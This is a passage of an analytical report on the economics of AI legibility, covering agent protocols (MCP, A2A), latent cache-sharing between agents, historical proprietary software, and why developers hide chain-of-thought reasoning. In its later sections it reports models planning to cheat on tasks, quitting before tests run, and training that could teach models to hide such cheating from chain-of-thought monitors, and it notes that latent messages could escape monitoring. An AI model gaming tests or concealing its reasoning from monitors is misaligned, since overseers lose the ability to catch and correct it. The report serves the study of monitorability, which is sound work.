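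Insurers could judge legibility better than auditors paid by the seller, because an insurer that wrongly accepts a system as legible pays for the accidents. But to set a premium, an insurer needs a measurement that predicts claims, and nobody has shown that measurements of legibility do. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability lacks standard benchmarks, needs a lot of computing and expert labour, and can produce "explanation theater", persuasive stories that fail under scrutiny. They also accept that the necessary tools and institutions don't yet exist at scale. Until they do, test results and accident histories will be cheaper for insurers to use and easier to compare between firms.

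Even with a good measurement, an insurer would care about losses only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $10 million accident as in a $1 billion disaster, so it has no reason to pay for legibility that would only help prevent losses above $10 million.

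## Whether communication standards keep exchanges between AI agents readable

When AI systems from two companies cause harm together, a record of the messages between the systems can help show which company was at fault. Many companies will have such a record even though no law requires it. Their agents can't work together until the companies agree on a message format, and so far companies have mostly agreed on formats that people can read.

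### Why firms want a common format

If ten companies' agents all need to work with one another, engineers have to build 45 connections, one for each pair. A shared standard reduces that to ten, because each company connects its agent to the standard once. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in finance and supply chains who had to write new code for every pairing.

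A standard also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, write the amount a customer will pay for a product as

r + v(y)

Here r is the product's value on its own, and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of y users. Each new user adds less than the one before. For example, let v be the square root of y in dollars, and take one firm with 64 customers and another with 36. If their products are incompatible, the network is worth $8 to each of the larger firm's customers and $6 to each of the smaller firm's. If they are compatible, it is worth $10 to everyone, but the larger firm loses its $2 advantage. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that firms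 probably seek incompatibility too often.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains that a standard can outlive its usefulness because the first users to leave it bear most of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else. A readable format that spreads early could therefore last for a while even after a faster one appears.

AI companies have been more willing to share standards than one might expect from Katz and Shapiro's result. Google launched its agent standard in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, two months later. No company yet had a dominant network of agents, so none had much advantage to protect.

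### One tool call and one delegated task

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for otters. Its software sends a web request with this at its core:

`{"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"search","arguments":{"q":"otters"}}}`

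This is JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The full request also contains the name and version of the program that sent it. The tool replies in JSON too, and if it needs permission, the reply can be a question such as "Delete 3 files?" The sample reply with that question also includes 44 random-looking characters, which are text in a common encoding that anyone can decode to find that the files are called a, b and c. A tool could encrypt that part instead, because the agent only has to send it back unchanged.

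A log of these exchanges would show which program called which tool, what it requested, what the tool returned and whether anyone approved any deletion, but not why the model made the request.

MCP's July 2026 revision made these logs more informative, although its main purpose was to make the protocol cheaper to run at scale. Previously, a tool's server could remember earlier requests in a session, so a later request might make little sense by itself. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* explains that the company pushed to remove sessions because they were hard to run across a large cloud service. A shopping tool can now give the agent a basket number to include in each later call, so a reader can follow the basket through the log.

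Google's standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers an agent that hands work to another agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, uses the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route from another company's agent:

1. The planner's software downloads the other agent's card, a public file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it.
2. It sends a message: "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls."
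3. The other agent opens a task with its own number and reports that it is working.
4. It sends the route and marks the task as completed.

Both companies can log the request, the time each stage took and the result. But the planner's owner can't see which tools the other agent used or how it chose the route. This is deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "Opaque Execution" one of its principles, and the protocol assumes that an agent's tools, memory, model and plan are hidden.

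A2A doesn't guarantee that messages are readable either. Each part of a message can be text, structured data, a web address or raw bytes. Two agents that shared a private encoding could use it to send content as raw bytes and still follow the standard.

### How widely firms use them

By December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and were downloading MCP's software kits 97 million times a month. Machine Herald (2026) attributes these figures to TechCrunch and the Linux Foundation. More than 150 organisations support A2A. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps, and the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A in August 2025.

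In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body behind the observability guide. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, had 247 member organisations by then (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). Counts of downloads and supporters are a poor measure of how much work passes through either protocol. But direct competitors agreed to share control of both without a mandate. As a result, both customers and developers get a record they can read.

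### What happened to web traffic

Older internet standards suggest that this readability might not last. Mail programs exchanged plain-text commands such as "MAIL FROM", followed by an address. Early browsers requested a page with a line of text beginning with "GET". Engineers could type these commands by hand and read the replies, so they could easily write compatible programs and find faults.

In 2015 the web's standards body published HTTP/2, which replaced HTTP's text format with a binary one for speed. A browser could now mix many requests on one connection, and common phrases took up less space. The standard numbers these phrases in a table. "GET" is number 2, so the browser can send it as the single byte 10000010, where the first 1 means "look this up in the table" and the other seven digits are 2 in binary.

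Few people can read that byte on sight, but the table is public. Free tools such as Wireshark convert the bytes back into words, and browsers show their own requests to developers as text, so engineers lost very little. The switch was also easy because a browser and a website check whether both support HTTP/2 and otherwise use the older version. Early adopters could therefore still reach everyone, which avoided the disadvantage of moving first that Farrell and Saloner describe.

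A shared standard has to be documented, but it doesn't have to be readable without tools. A2A already has a binary version alongside two in JSON. Tyk's *A2A protocol* reports that one of the JSON versions is the most common. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to start with a version they can debug from a command line, even if they later release the binary one.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents recognised each other as machines and switched from speech to bursts of sound. The bursts carried text in a published encoding, so anyone with the right software could read an exchange that might sound like a private language.

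### When models exchange their internal numbers

No such table exists for the numbers inside a model. As a transformer reads text, each layer stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, in the KV cache and consults them when processing later tokens. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) gives dimensions for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that work out to 73,728 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the cache for a 100-token message is about 15 megabytes, while the text is around 500 bytes.

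The layout of the K-V cache is public, but nobody has documented what its numbers mean, because their meaning comes from training. In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) point out that separately trained models produce incompatible caches even for the same text, and that the differences compound from layer to layer. One HTTP/2 decoder works for every website, but a cache decoder would have to be trained separately for each model, and its output would be an after-the-fact explanation.

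Models can use each other's caches even though people can't read them. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form another could use. In one test, a model with 0.5 billion weights helped a slightly larger one answer multiple-choice questions. The pair took 1,596 milliseconds per question and got 41.0% right when the smaller model wrote its advice as text, compared with 445 milliseconds and 42.9% when it passed on its cache. Across the main tests, passing on the cache was 2.5 times as fast as text on average, and accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher.

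In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built LatentMAS, a system in which agents work together with almost no text. In one arrangement, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three use latent reasoning and each passes its cache to the next agent, so only the solver writes text. In another, specialists in code, maths and science report to a summariser.

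| LatentMAS compared with the same team using text | Four agents in a line | Specialists and a summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 times faster | 4.3 times faster |
| Tokens written | 70.8% fewer | 83.7% fewer |
| Average accuracy gain | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy gain of up to 14.6% is larger because it compares the team with a single model. Accuracy sometimes fell. On school mathematics, for example, a team built from a 4-billion-weight model scored 88.2% instead of 89.8%. The commercial appeal is mostly speed and saved computing.

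It is also unclear how much the agents communicate. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested LatentMAS by replacing each message with one the same sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the original latent messages had raised a 4-billion-weight model's score by 15 points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on information about the problem. A person reading text messages would have noticed that they were about something else, but with latent messages it took a controlled experiment to find out whether the content mattered at all.

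### Why this is easier inside one firm

Copies of the same model can use each other's caches without conversion, but different models usually need a trained translator. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built translators between Qwen3 models of different sizes and one from a Mistral model to a Qwen model, so translation between different companies' models is technically possible. But training a translator required the internal states of both models, which companies that sell closed models don't share.

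The number of translators is another obstacle. Ten models need 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair. Dery and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduce this to 20 by giving each model one translator into a shared set of internal numbers and one out of it. They tested this on small models of their own, with 100 to 400 million weights, and each translator was about a quarter the size of its model.

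A shared set of numbers like this could in principle become an industry standard, but each firm would have to let someone else train on its model's internal states and would probably need new translators whenever it released a new model. Sharing caches could also leak secrets. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that internal states may contain sensitive information even when people can't read them. Text avoids most of these problems and works with any language model, including future ones.

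These obstacles mostly disappear when one company owns all the agents. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the coordination problems that economists attribute to networks. Here, ownership would also remove the need for a format that other firms can understand. If a company's agents hand over work a million times a day and each handoff takes 1.15 seconds less, as in the Cache-to-Cache test, the company would save about 320 hours of processing a day.

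*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes current multi-agent systems as coordinating entirely through natural language, but outsiders can't check what the largest developers run internally. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to disclose whether their agents communicate through internal states or receive parts of each other's caches. It adds that opaque serial depth, which measures how much a model can compute unseen, could miss such communication because sharing caches may increase the depth only slightly.

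A company may still prefer text for its own reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written to one another, which they could not have done if the agents had exchanged caches. But neither MCP nor A2A gives a company a reason to keep its agents' internal messages readable. If a customer uses A2A to give a job to an agent that divides it among a thousand others, the customer's log will contain the request, a few status reports and the result, whether the thousand agents exchanged text or numbers.

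## Commercial products that stayed unreadable because it paid

Decades before AI agents existed, software companies were selling products that only they could read. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into object code that a processor runs, so a company can sell the object code and keep the source code to itself.

### IBM stops shipping source code

In the 1970s, IBM shipped source code with VM/370, an operating system that lets one mainframe act as several computers. According to IBM (2022), customers made their own changes and often shared them. Varian (1997), a VM customer, describes some of these changes in *VM and the VM Community*. Jim Best of Pratt & Whitney wrote three lines of code that tripled the rate at which VM could swap data between memory and a storage drum. Robert Fisher of Texas Instruments needed to run another IBM operating system, MVS, inside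 VM, where some sites were getting as little as 2% of its usual throughput. Fisher rewrote parts of VM and worked out how to reach 90%, and IBM built many of these ideas into one of its own products.

On 8 February 1983, IBM announced that it would release some new programs and versions as object code only. It said this would better protect its "programming investment and technology" (IBM, 1983). New licence terms also banned customers from converting object code back into a readable form. Instead of source code, IBM promised diagnostic guides and "user exits", fixed points where customers could attach their own code.

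IBM had good reason to worry about copying. Fujitsu sold rewritten versions of MVS, and the two companies went to arbitration over software copyright. Tech Monitor thought Fujitsu clearly won, but the ruling let IBM withhold the source code of future MVS releases from Fujitsu. Customers also suspected another motive. *Session S987* (1988), one member's notes from a meeting of the IBM user group SHARE, gives IBM's aims as protecting trade secrets and stopping customers' programmers from modifying the software. IBM's letter partly supports this suspicion, since it presents a reduced need for customer modifications as a benefit.

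At a SHARE meeting in 1983, protesters circulated buttons reading "When Source is Outlawed, Only Outlaws will have Source", according to an eyewitness quoted in *IBM policies on distribution of "source"*. Two years later, SHARE's VM group sent IBM a paper arguing against its policy of withholding source, and IBM chose not to reply. Datamation (1987) reported that by July 1987 IBM had released at least 100 programs without some or all of their source. Small companies that sold add-ons had the most to lose. Stan Rintel's company, which had 22 employees, sold a product that controlled IBM's compiler for the business language COBOL. Rintel said that without the source of IBM's new compiler, his company couldn't support customers who moved to it.

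But most of the vendors Datamation interviewed said the policy had not hurt them yet, and many independent vendors withheld their own source code too. Customers also kept buying VM, even though they were waiting longer for IBM to fix bugs that they could once have fixed themselves. Varian counts more than 10,000 installations in late 1985 and 20,000 licences in 1989. The first version of VM under the new policy, VM/PC, failed, and Varian blames this partly on users being unable to correct its faults. Varian's view that the policy lost IBM many opportunities is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared those losses with what IBM saved by making its software harder to copy.

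In 1989, two rival IBM laboratories were developing different parts of VM. One of them shipped a component that reset the system if it was running on the other laboratory's version, and withheld the source of that module to hide this. Customers were furious, and within three weeks IBM issued several fixes, one of which restored the source. By 1997, IBM had moved a significant part of VM back out of the policy. Customer pressure achieved this without a mandate, but it took most of 14 years, and customers still couldn't rebuild the whole system.

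### Microsoft's document formats

Microsoft withheld the layout of the files its customers created. Word's older .doc format closely followed how the program arranged data in memory. With an option called fast save, Word added new text to the end of the file and updated a table that listed the pieces in order, instead of rewriting the whole file after each edit. A rival program that read the bytes from start to finish could therefore put the sentences in the wrong order.

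Joel Spolsky, who had worked on Excel, argued in 2008 that Microsoft had designed its Office file formats for speed on slow computers, not to confuse anyone. That may be true of the original design, but the formats also made it expensive for customers to leave. If a rival product would save a company $100 per employee each year, but converting old documents would cost $250 per employee, the switch would take two and a half years to pay for itself. If good documentation cut the conversion cost to $50, it would take six months.

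In February 2006, competitors including IBM, Nokia and Sun complained to the European Commission about Microsoft (Agence Europe, *Microsoft once again in Commission's sights*). They stood to gain from easier switching, but customers objected too. Becta, a British education agency, told the Commission that barriers to switching also harmed learners, teachers and parents (Out-Law News). On 14 January 2008, the Commission announced that it had opened two antitrust investigations, one of them into whether rival products could work with Microsoft's (European Commission memo, 2008).

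Two days later, Microsoft announced that anyone would be able to download its documentation for .doc, .xls and .ppt files. Despite the timing, the immediate cause was a request from national standards bodies, not pressure from the Commission. Microsoft's *Mapping documents in the binary format (.doc; .xls; .ppt)* explains that the company had made the decision the week before, after those bodies asked for better access to the old formats. Microsoft wanted them to approve its newer, text-based format as an international standard. The change was also smaller than it looked, because since 2006 Microsoft had given the documents free to anyone who sent an email, and hundreds of companies already had them.

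The legal pressure is clearer in what followed. In February, Microsoft released over 30,000 pages on how Windows computers communicate, which it had previously shared only under a trade-secret licence. On the press call, Microsoft (2008) linked the change to a European court judgment against it in September 2007, and one executive said the company had created the documents for American and European regulators. Later that year, Microsoft published nearly 5,000 new pages on the Office formats, so the documents it had been emailing to people were probably far from complete.

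The Commission responded coolly to the February announcement, pointing out that Microsoft had made at least four similar statements before. *Microsoft Makes Major “Openness” Announcement on Eve of BRM (Updated)*, a commentary from that week, also credits commercial pressure, including web-based alternatives from Google and IBM. Nobody can fully separate these causes, but Microsoft seems unlikely to have published so much without the court case. It disclosed only how its products connected with other people's. Word's source code stayed secret, so customers could move their documents but still couldn't see how the program worked.

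### Voting machines and COMPAS

American election officials bought voting machines whose software was a trade secret, even though public bodies might seem better placed than ordinary customers to insist on readable products. Laboratories tested the machines, but the manufacturers paid for the tests and the reports were usually confidential.

In 2003, code from the voting-machine manufacturer Diebold turned up on an open internet server. Until then, neither voters nor independent researchers had been able to read it. Computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities examined the code and found that a voter with a home-made smartcard could vote repeatedly. Diebold replied that the code was out of date.

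A disputed election in Florida shows whom this secrecy can harm. In November 2006, voting machines in Sarasota County recorded no choice on about 18,000 ballots in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. The losing candidate, Christine Jennings, asked to examine the source code, but a judge refused in order to protect the manufacturer's trade secrets. Experts working for the state read the code and found security weaknesses but no fault that explained the missing votes. Many people now blame a confusing screen layout.

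States eventually intervened. California ordered its own review of several voting machine manufacturers' code in 2007 and put strict conditions on machines it had previously approved. Florida moved most voters to paper ballots. Officials can use paper ballots to check a count without understanding the software. This removed much of the need for legible machines, and most of the code is still proprietary.

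The method behind COMPAS, the risk score that Rudin criticises, has stayed secret for longer. A Wisconsin judge cited a high COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison in 2013. Loomis could see the score and check the answers behind it, but he could not see how the company weighted them. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, but told judges not to rely on the score alone and required a written warning that the company treats the method as a trade secret.

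After a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, he found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not work out how much it had raised his risk score. A points table would have quickly shown him. The company that sells COMPAS gains from keeping its method away from competitors. The people who lose most are defendants and prisoners, who don't choose the product, while the courts that buy it have much less reason to complain.

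### Speed and concealment

Websites send browsers programs written in JavaScript, and most large sites compress them first. Take this line:

`function total(price, quantity) { return price * quantity; }`

A compression tool might send it as:

`function t(n,r){return n*r}`

Both do the same calculation, but the second has 27 characters instead of 60. Browsers can download it faster, and the site pays for less data. Developers keep the original and a file called a source map, which links each part of the short version to the long one. When a fault appears, their browser can show them the readable code. Some companies also like that compression makes copying harder, but speed alone explains why it is standard. Compression hides the readable code from visitors, but few of them wanted to see it, and engineers lose almost nothing.

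Volkswagen used unreadable code to hide a crime. The software in about 11 million diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests, partly from how little the steering wheel moved, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. This let Volkswagen sell cars that seemed clean and cheap to run, while their exhaust harmed the health of people who breathed it.

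Volkswagen's engineers knew what its emissions software did, but regulators approved the cars without reading the code. Outside researchers exposed the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the company admitted cheating in 2015. So testing can uncover concealment without access to the code, as long as the product can't detect the test.

### Why companies publish source code anyway

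Open-source software is the best evidence that the market can also supply public legibility. Anyone may read, change and share its source code. It now runs most cloud servers and phones, and very little of its spread depended on government mandates.

Companies mainly support open-source software because it helps them sell something else. In 2001, IBM spent about $1 billion on the Linux operating system because it could sell computers and services to go with it. Google gave Android away to put its search engine and app store on more phones. These firms also share the cost of maintaining code that wouldn't give any of them an edge over the others. VM/370 fits this pattern, since IBM earned most of its money from hardware when it was sharing source freely.

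Some of these benefits come from reading the code. A company that finds a fault can fix it without waiting for a supplier, as Fisher did at Texas Instruments. But most users never read the source and just want software that is free and doesn't tie them to one seller. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that affected hundreds of thousands of websites. The flawed code had been public for two years, but being able to read it had not given anyone enough reason to do so.

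When someone does read a program's code, other people can benefit too. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a small compression program, and found a back door that could have given an attacker control of huge numbers of computers. He could investigate because the code was open, even though the attacker had hidden parts of the back door in test files. Most of the benefit went to people who had never heard of xz, so it belongs in S, the value of legibility to everyone else.

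Private rules keep some of this code open. The licence on Linux requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source. The copyright owners set this condition, which needs no special law. But it leaves a large gap, because a company that only runs its modified version on its own servers doesn't have to share anything.

### When sellers open their products

| Product | Main motive for withholding | Who kept a readable version | What opened it |
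|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's mainframe software | Protection from copying | IBM | Customer pressure, in part |
| Microsoft's Office formats | Speed at first, then lock-in | Microsoft | Standards bodies and antitrust cases |
| Voting machines | Protection from copying | Manufacturers | A leak and state reviews, in part |
| COMPAS | Protection from copying | Its maker | Nothing so far |
| Compressed JavaScript | Speed | The site's developers | Rarely an issue |
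| Volkswagen's engine software | Concealment | Volkswagen and its supplier | Road tests, then regulators |

In all six cases the developers could still read their own products, while customers and the public could read little or nothing of them. The sample is skewed, because products become famous when their secrecy causes trouble. Still, together with open source, these cases suggest that sellers keep a product readable to themselves and open it to others when that brings in users, when a powerful buyer insists, or when a government steps in.

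Powerful buyers often get access only for themselves. In 2003, when several governments were considering Linux, Microsoft began letting governments inspect the source code of Windows, but it did not extend this access to other customers. Rintel had likewise heard that IBM made private arrangements with individual companies. A large bank might get similar access to an AI model's reasoning without its own customers benefiting.

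The rule also may not hold for AI, because it depends on the seller having a readable original. All these sellers had one, which a court, a customer or a leak could expose. A neural network's weights have no readable original, so if a developer moved to latent reasoning, its own engineers would have no readable version either, and a government that demanded access would get only numbers.

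## Why AI developers hide how their systems reason

For now, the leading AI developers can read their models' reasoning because it is written in text, but they show customers only summaries. They do this partly to stop rivals from copying their models and partly because the raw reasoning can be embarrassing.

### How a chain of thought helps a rival

In distillation, a rival collects a stronger model's responses to many questions and trains its own model to predict them token by token. In OpenAI's sample response, the customer can read only 162 of the 1,186 tokens, so the full text would give a rival about seven times as much material. The hidden part is also the most instructive, because it contains the model's failed attempts and shows how it detected the failures.

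*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) trained small models on full reasoning, on reasoning rewritten to hinder copying, and on final answers alone. It then tested them on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH):

| Small model and test | Full reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
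| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |

Part of the gap probably arises because a model trained only on answers learns to skip the reasoning steps. But a rival who could see only answers would have the same problem.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, treats adversarial distillation (training a model on another model's outputs without permission) as a security risk. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) on the practice calls chains of thought a prime target and warns that the copy may reproduce the original model's abilities without its safety measures.

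### From o1 to summaries

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024 by hiding the raw chain of thought of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's thoughts. Monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to follow company policy, but it also did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training. It admitted that hiding the text had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by showing a summary and teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answers.

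OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning from users. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision to hide it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, and showed users the whole chain of thought. This fits the history of open-source software, since DeepSeek was a newcomer that could gain many users and had little to lose from being copied. Anthropic and Google also showed raw reasoning from some of their early reasoning models, but both later switched to summaries.

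By 2026, customers of GPT, Claude and Gemini all received summaries of the models' reasoning, while open-weight models still showed the reasoning itself. Some users may not mind getting only a summary. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's essay, points out that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing. That is a good reason to put them behind a button, separate from the answer, but not to withhold them.

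### The dispute over Chinese copying

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation can also be legitimate, and that AI developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

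The American government followed on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the six extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that their tactics included extracting chains of thought. They also call DeepSeek's published $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, V3 is weaker evidence that a follower can catch up cheaply on its own.

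The advisory makes detailed allegations without publishing its evidence, and some details look careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. The ministry considers distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

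The two governments had already discussed the matter privately at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report. An American official said Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but had made no concrete commitments. The official also said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

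### Whether hiding the reasoning stops copying

Hiding o1's reasoning did not stop researchers from using its answers to train another model. The Reuters report describes a November 2024 paper, two months after o1's release, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train a model from Alibaba.

A copier can also ask a model for a substitute for its hidden reasoning. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. This would be an explanation written after the fact, but a student model can still learn from it.

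Summaries of a model's reasoning may help a copier nearly as much as the full text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested copying in which distillation is followed by further training that rewards correct answers. Models first trained on summaries and answers ended up about as good at mathematics as models first trained on full reasoning. The experiments used small models and only mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large rival copying a coding agent. But it suggests that earlier tests, which stopped before this second stage of training, overstated how well summaries protect against copying.

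These findings undermine the case for hiding reasoning from people who want to check it. Someone copying a model only needs text that teaches their own model something useful, which invented reasoning may do, while a customer or auditor needs the text the model actually used. So summaries probably hinder checking more than they hinder copying.

Other defences could be worse for customers than summaries, because a customer who gets a summary at least knows that something is missing. The American agencies advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, and Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*, notes that they want this done without telling the user. An honest customer whom the developer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing why.

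Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) propose a less harmful compromise in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. They remove the model's self-talk and reorder its intermediate conclusions, which preserves the information for human readers but disrupts distillation. It is uncertain whether this disruption would persist after further training. Javaheri and colleagues found that another method of altering the text stopped working at that stage unless the developer severely degraded its own model's output.

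Competition does protect some of what customers see. Javaheri and colleagues argue that developers can't remove useful steps from answers to make a model harder to copy, because users would switch to a model that kept them. A mathematician will notice steps missing from a proof, but can't tell what a summary of the model's reasoning left out.

### Secrecy about methods

Developers also withhold information about how they build their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), produced with researchers at other universities, scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including training data, model design and effects on society. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025.

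The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed, because the researchers made several of the tests harder in 2025 and added four new companies, all of which did badly. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. But of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, with OpenAI down 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index dropped from 74% to 30%. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture.

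These scores measure how much a company discloses, not how legible its systems are. DeepSeek scored 32 even though anyone can download its models and read their reasoning. IBM scored 95, but its disclosures do not show how a language model reached a particular answer.

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and earned around five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may therefore be getting some disclosure that consumers don't. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* instead attributes the pattern to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and finds little sign of industry-wide incentives. Four companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

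There is a safety argument for keeping methods secret. If OpenAI published exactly how it had made Astra reason with less written text, rivals could copy the technique sooner, and models that are harder to monitor would spread faster. This argument has some force for engineering details that competitors haven't worked out, but less for the general idea of recurrent depth, which academics had already published. It also supports the secrecy a company would want anyway for commercial reasons.

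A developer could let outsiders assess a model's legibility without explaining how to build it, by publishing the model's opaque serial depth or test results showing how readable its reasoning is. This would reveal that a technique exists and roughly how it affects legibility. That might encourage some imitation, but advertising a model's improved performance also encourages imitation.

### When people can game a published rule

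A company may hide a decision rule because people would exploit it. One points table built from FICO's data adds two points of risk if a lender inquired about the applicant this month. An applicant with a score of 5 who knew this could wait until next month to apply, and the predicted risk of default would drop from 50% to 32%, though the applicant would be no more likely to repay. A spammer who knows which phrases a filter blocks will avoid them, and a thief who knows that a bank checks transfers above $1,000 will send $990.

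Secrecy is a poor defence when people can find a system's rules by trial and error. Spammers can send test messages to their own accounts, so hiding how a spam filter works mainly inconveniences honest senders whose mail disappears.

Secrecy isn't needed to prevent gaming when people can't change the inputs, or when the company wants them to. Nobody can change their age to get a better result from the three-rule list that predicts arrests. A borrower who raises a credit score by paying every bill on time is a safer customer. COMPAS's maker could reasonably worry about people gaming some of the questionnaire, but not their age or past convictions.

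Sometimes the rule itself rewards the wrong thing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues recall in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that in 1902 the government of Hanoi paid citizens for rat tails, and people began farming rats. The government couldn't have kept the rule secret, because citizens had to know what to bring. It needed to pay for something more closely tied to reducing the number of rats.

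Language models raise the same problem when they refuse requests, because their raw reasoning might reveal what triggered the refusal and help a user reword the request. But OpenAI did not list this risk among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning, and the evidence that developers worry about copying is much stronger. At most, the risk of gaming justifies hiding a rule from people who could exploit it, while still letting auditors read it.

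### Reasoning that embarrasses its owner

A model's reasoning can include text that would embarrass its developer. OpenAI has reported that models planning to cheat on a task were often so open about it that they wrote "Let's hack". Journalists and lawyers could quote that line, which gives a company another reason to limit who sees the reasoning.

Showing some raw reasoning would cause harm as well as embarrassment. Baker and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make a dangerous chemical. The model might write down useful details before deciding to refuse. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that hidden reasoning can contain harmful material, passwords and personal data.

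A developer that had to show its model's chain of thought would be tempted to train the model to write something more presentable. That would damage one of the developer's best tools for catching misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues tested two monitors on a model that had learned two ways of cheating on programming tasks, one of which was to quit before all the tests had run. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and final outputs caught 60% of the cheating, while one that also read the chain of thought caught 95%. Much of that advantage would disappear if training taught the model to keep signs of cheating out of its chain of thought.

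DeepSeek's experience suggests that developers who show users a model's reasoning are tempted to train that reasoning to be acceptable. By its own account, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. It later checked the reasoning for harmful content and trained the model to avoid it. Users could read everything R1 wrote, but DeepSeek had trained some of that text to be acceptable.

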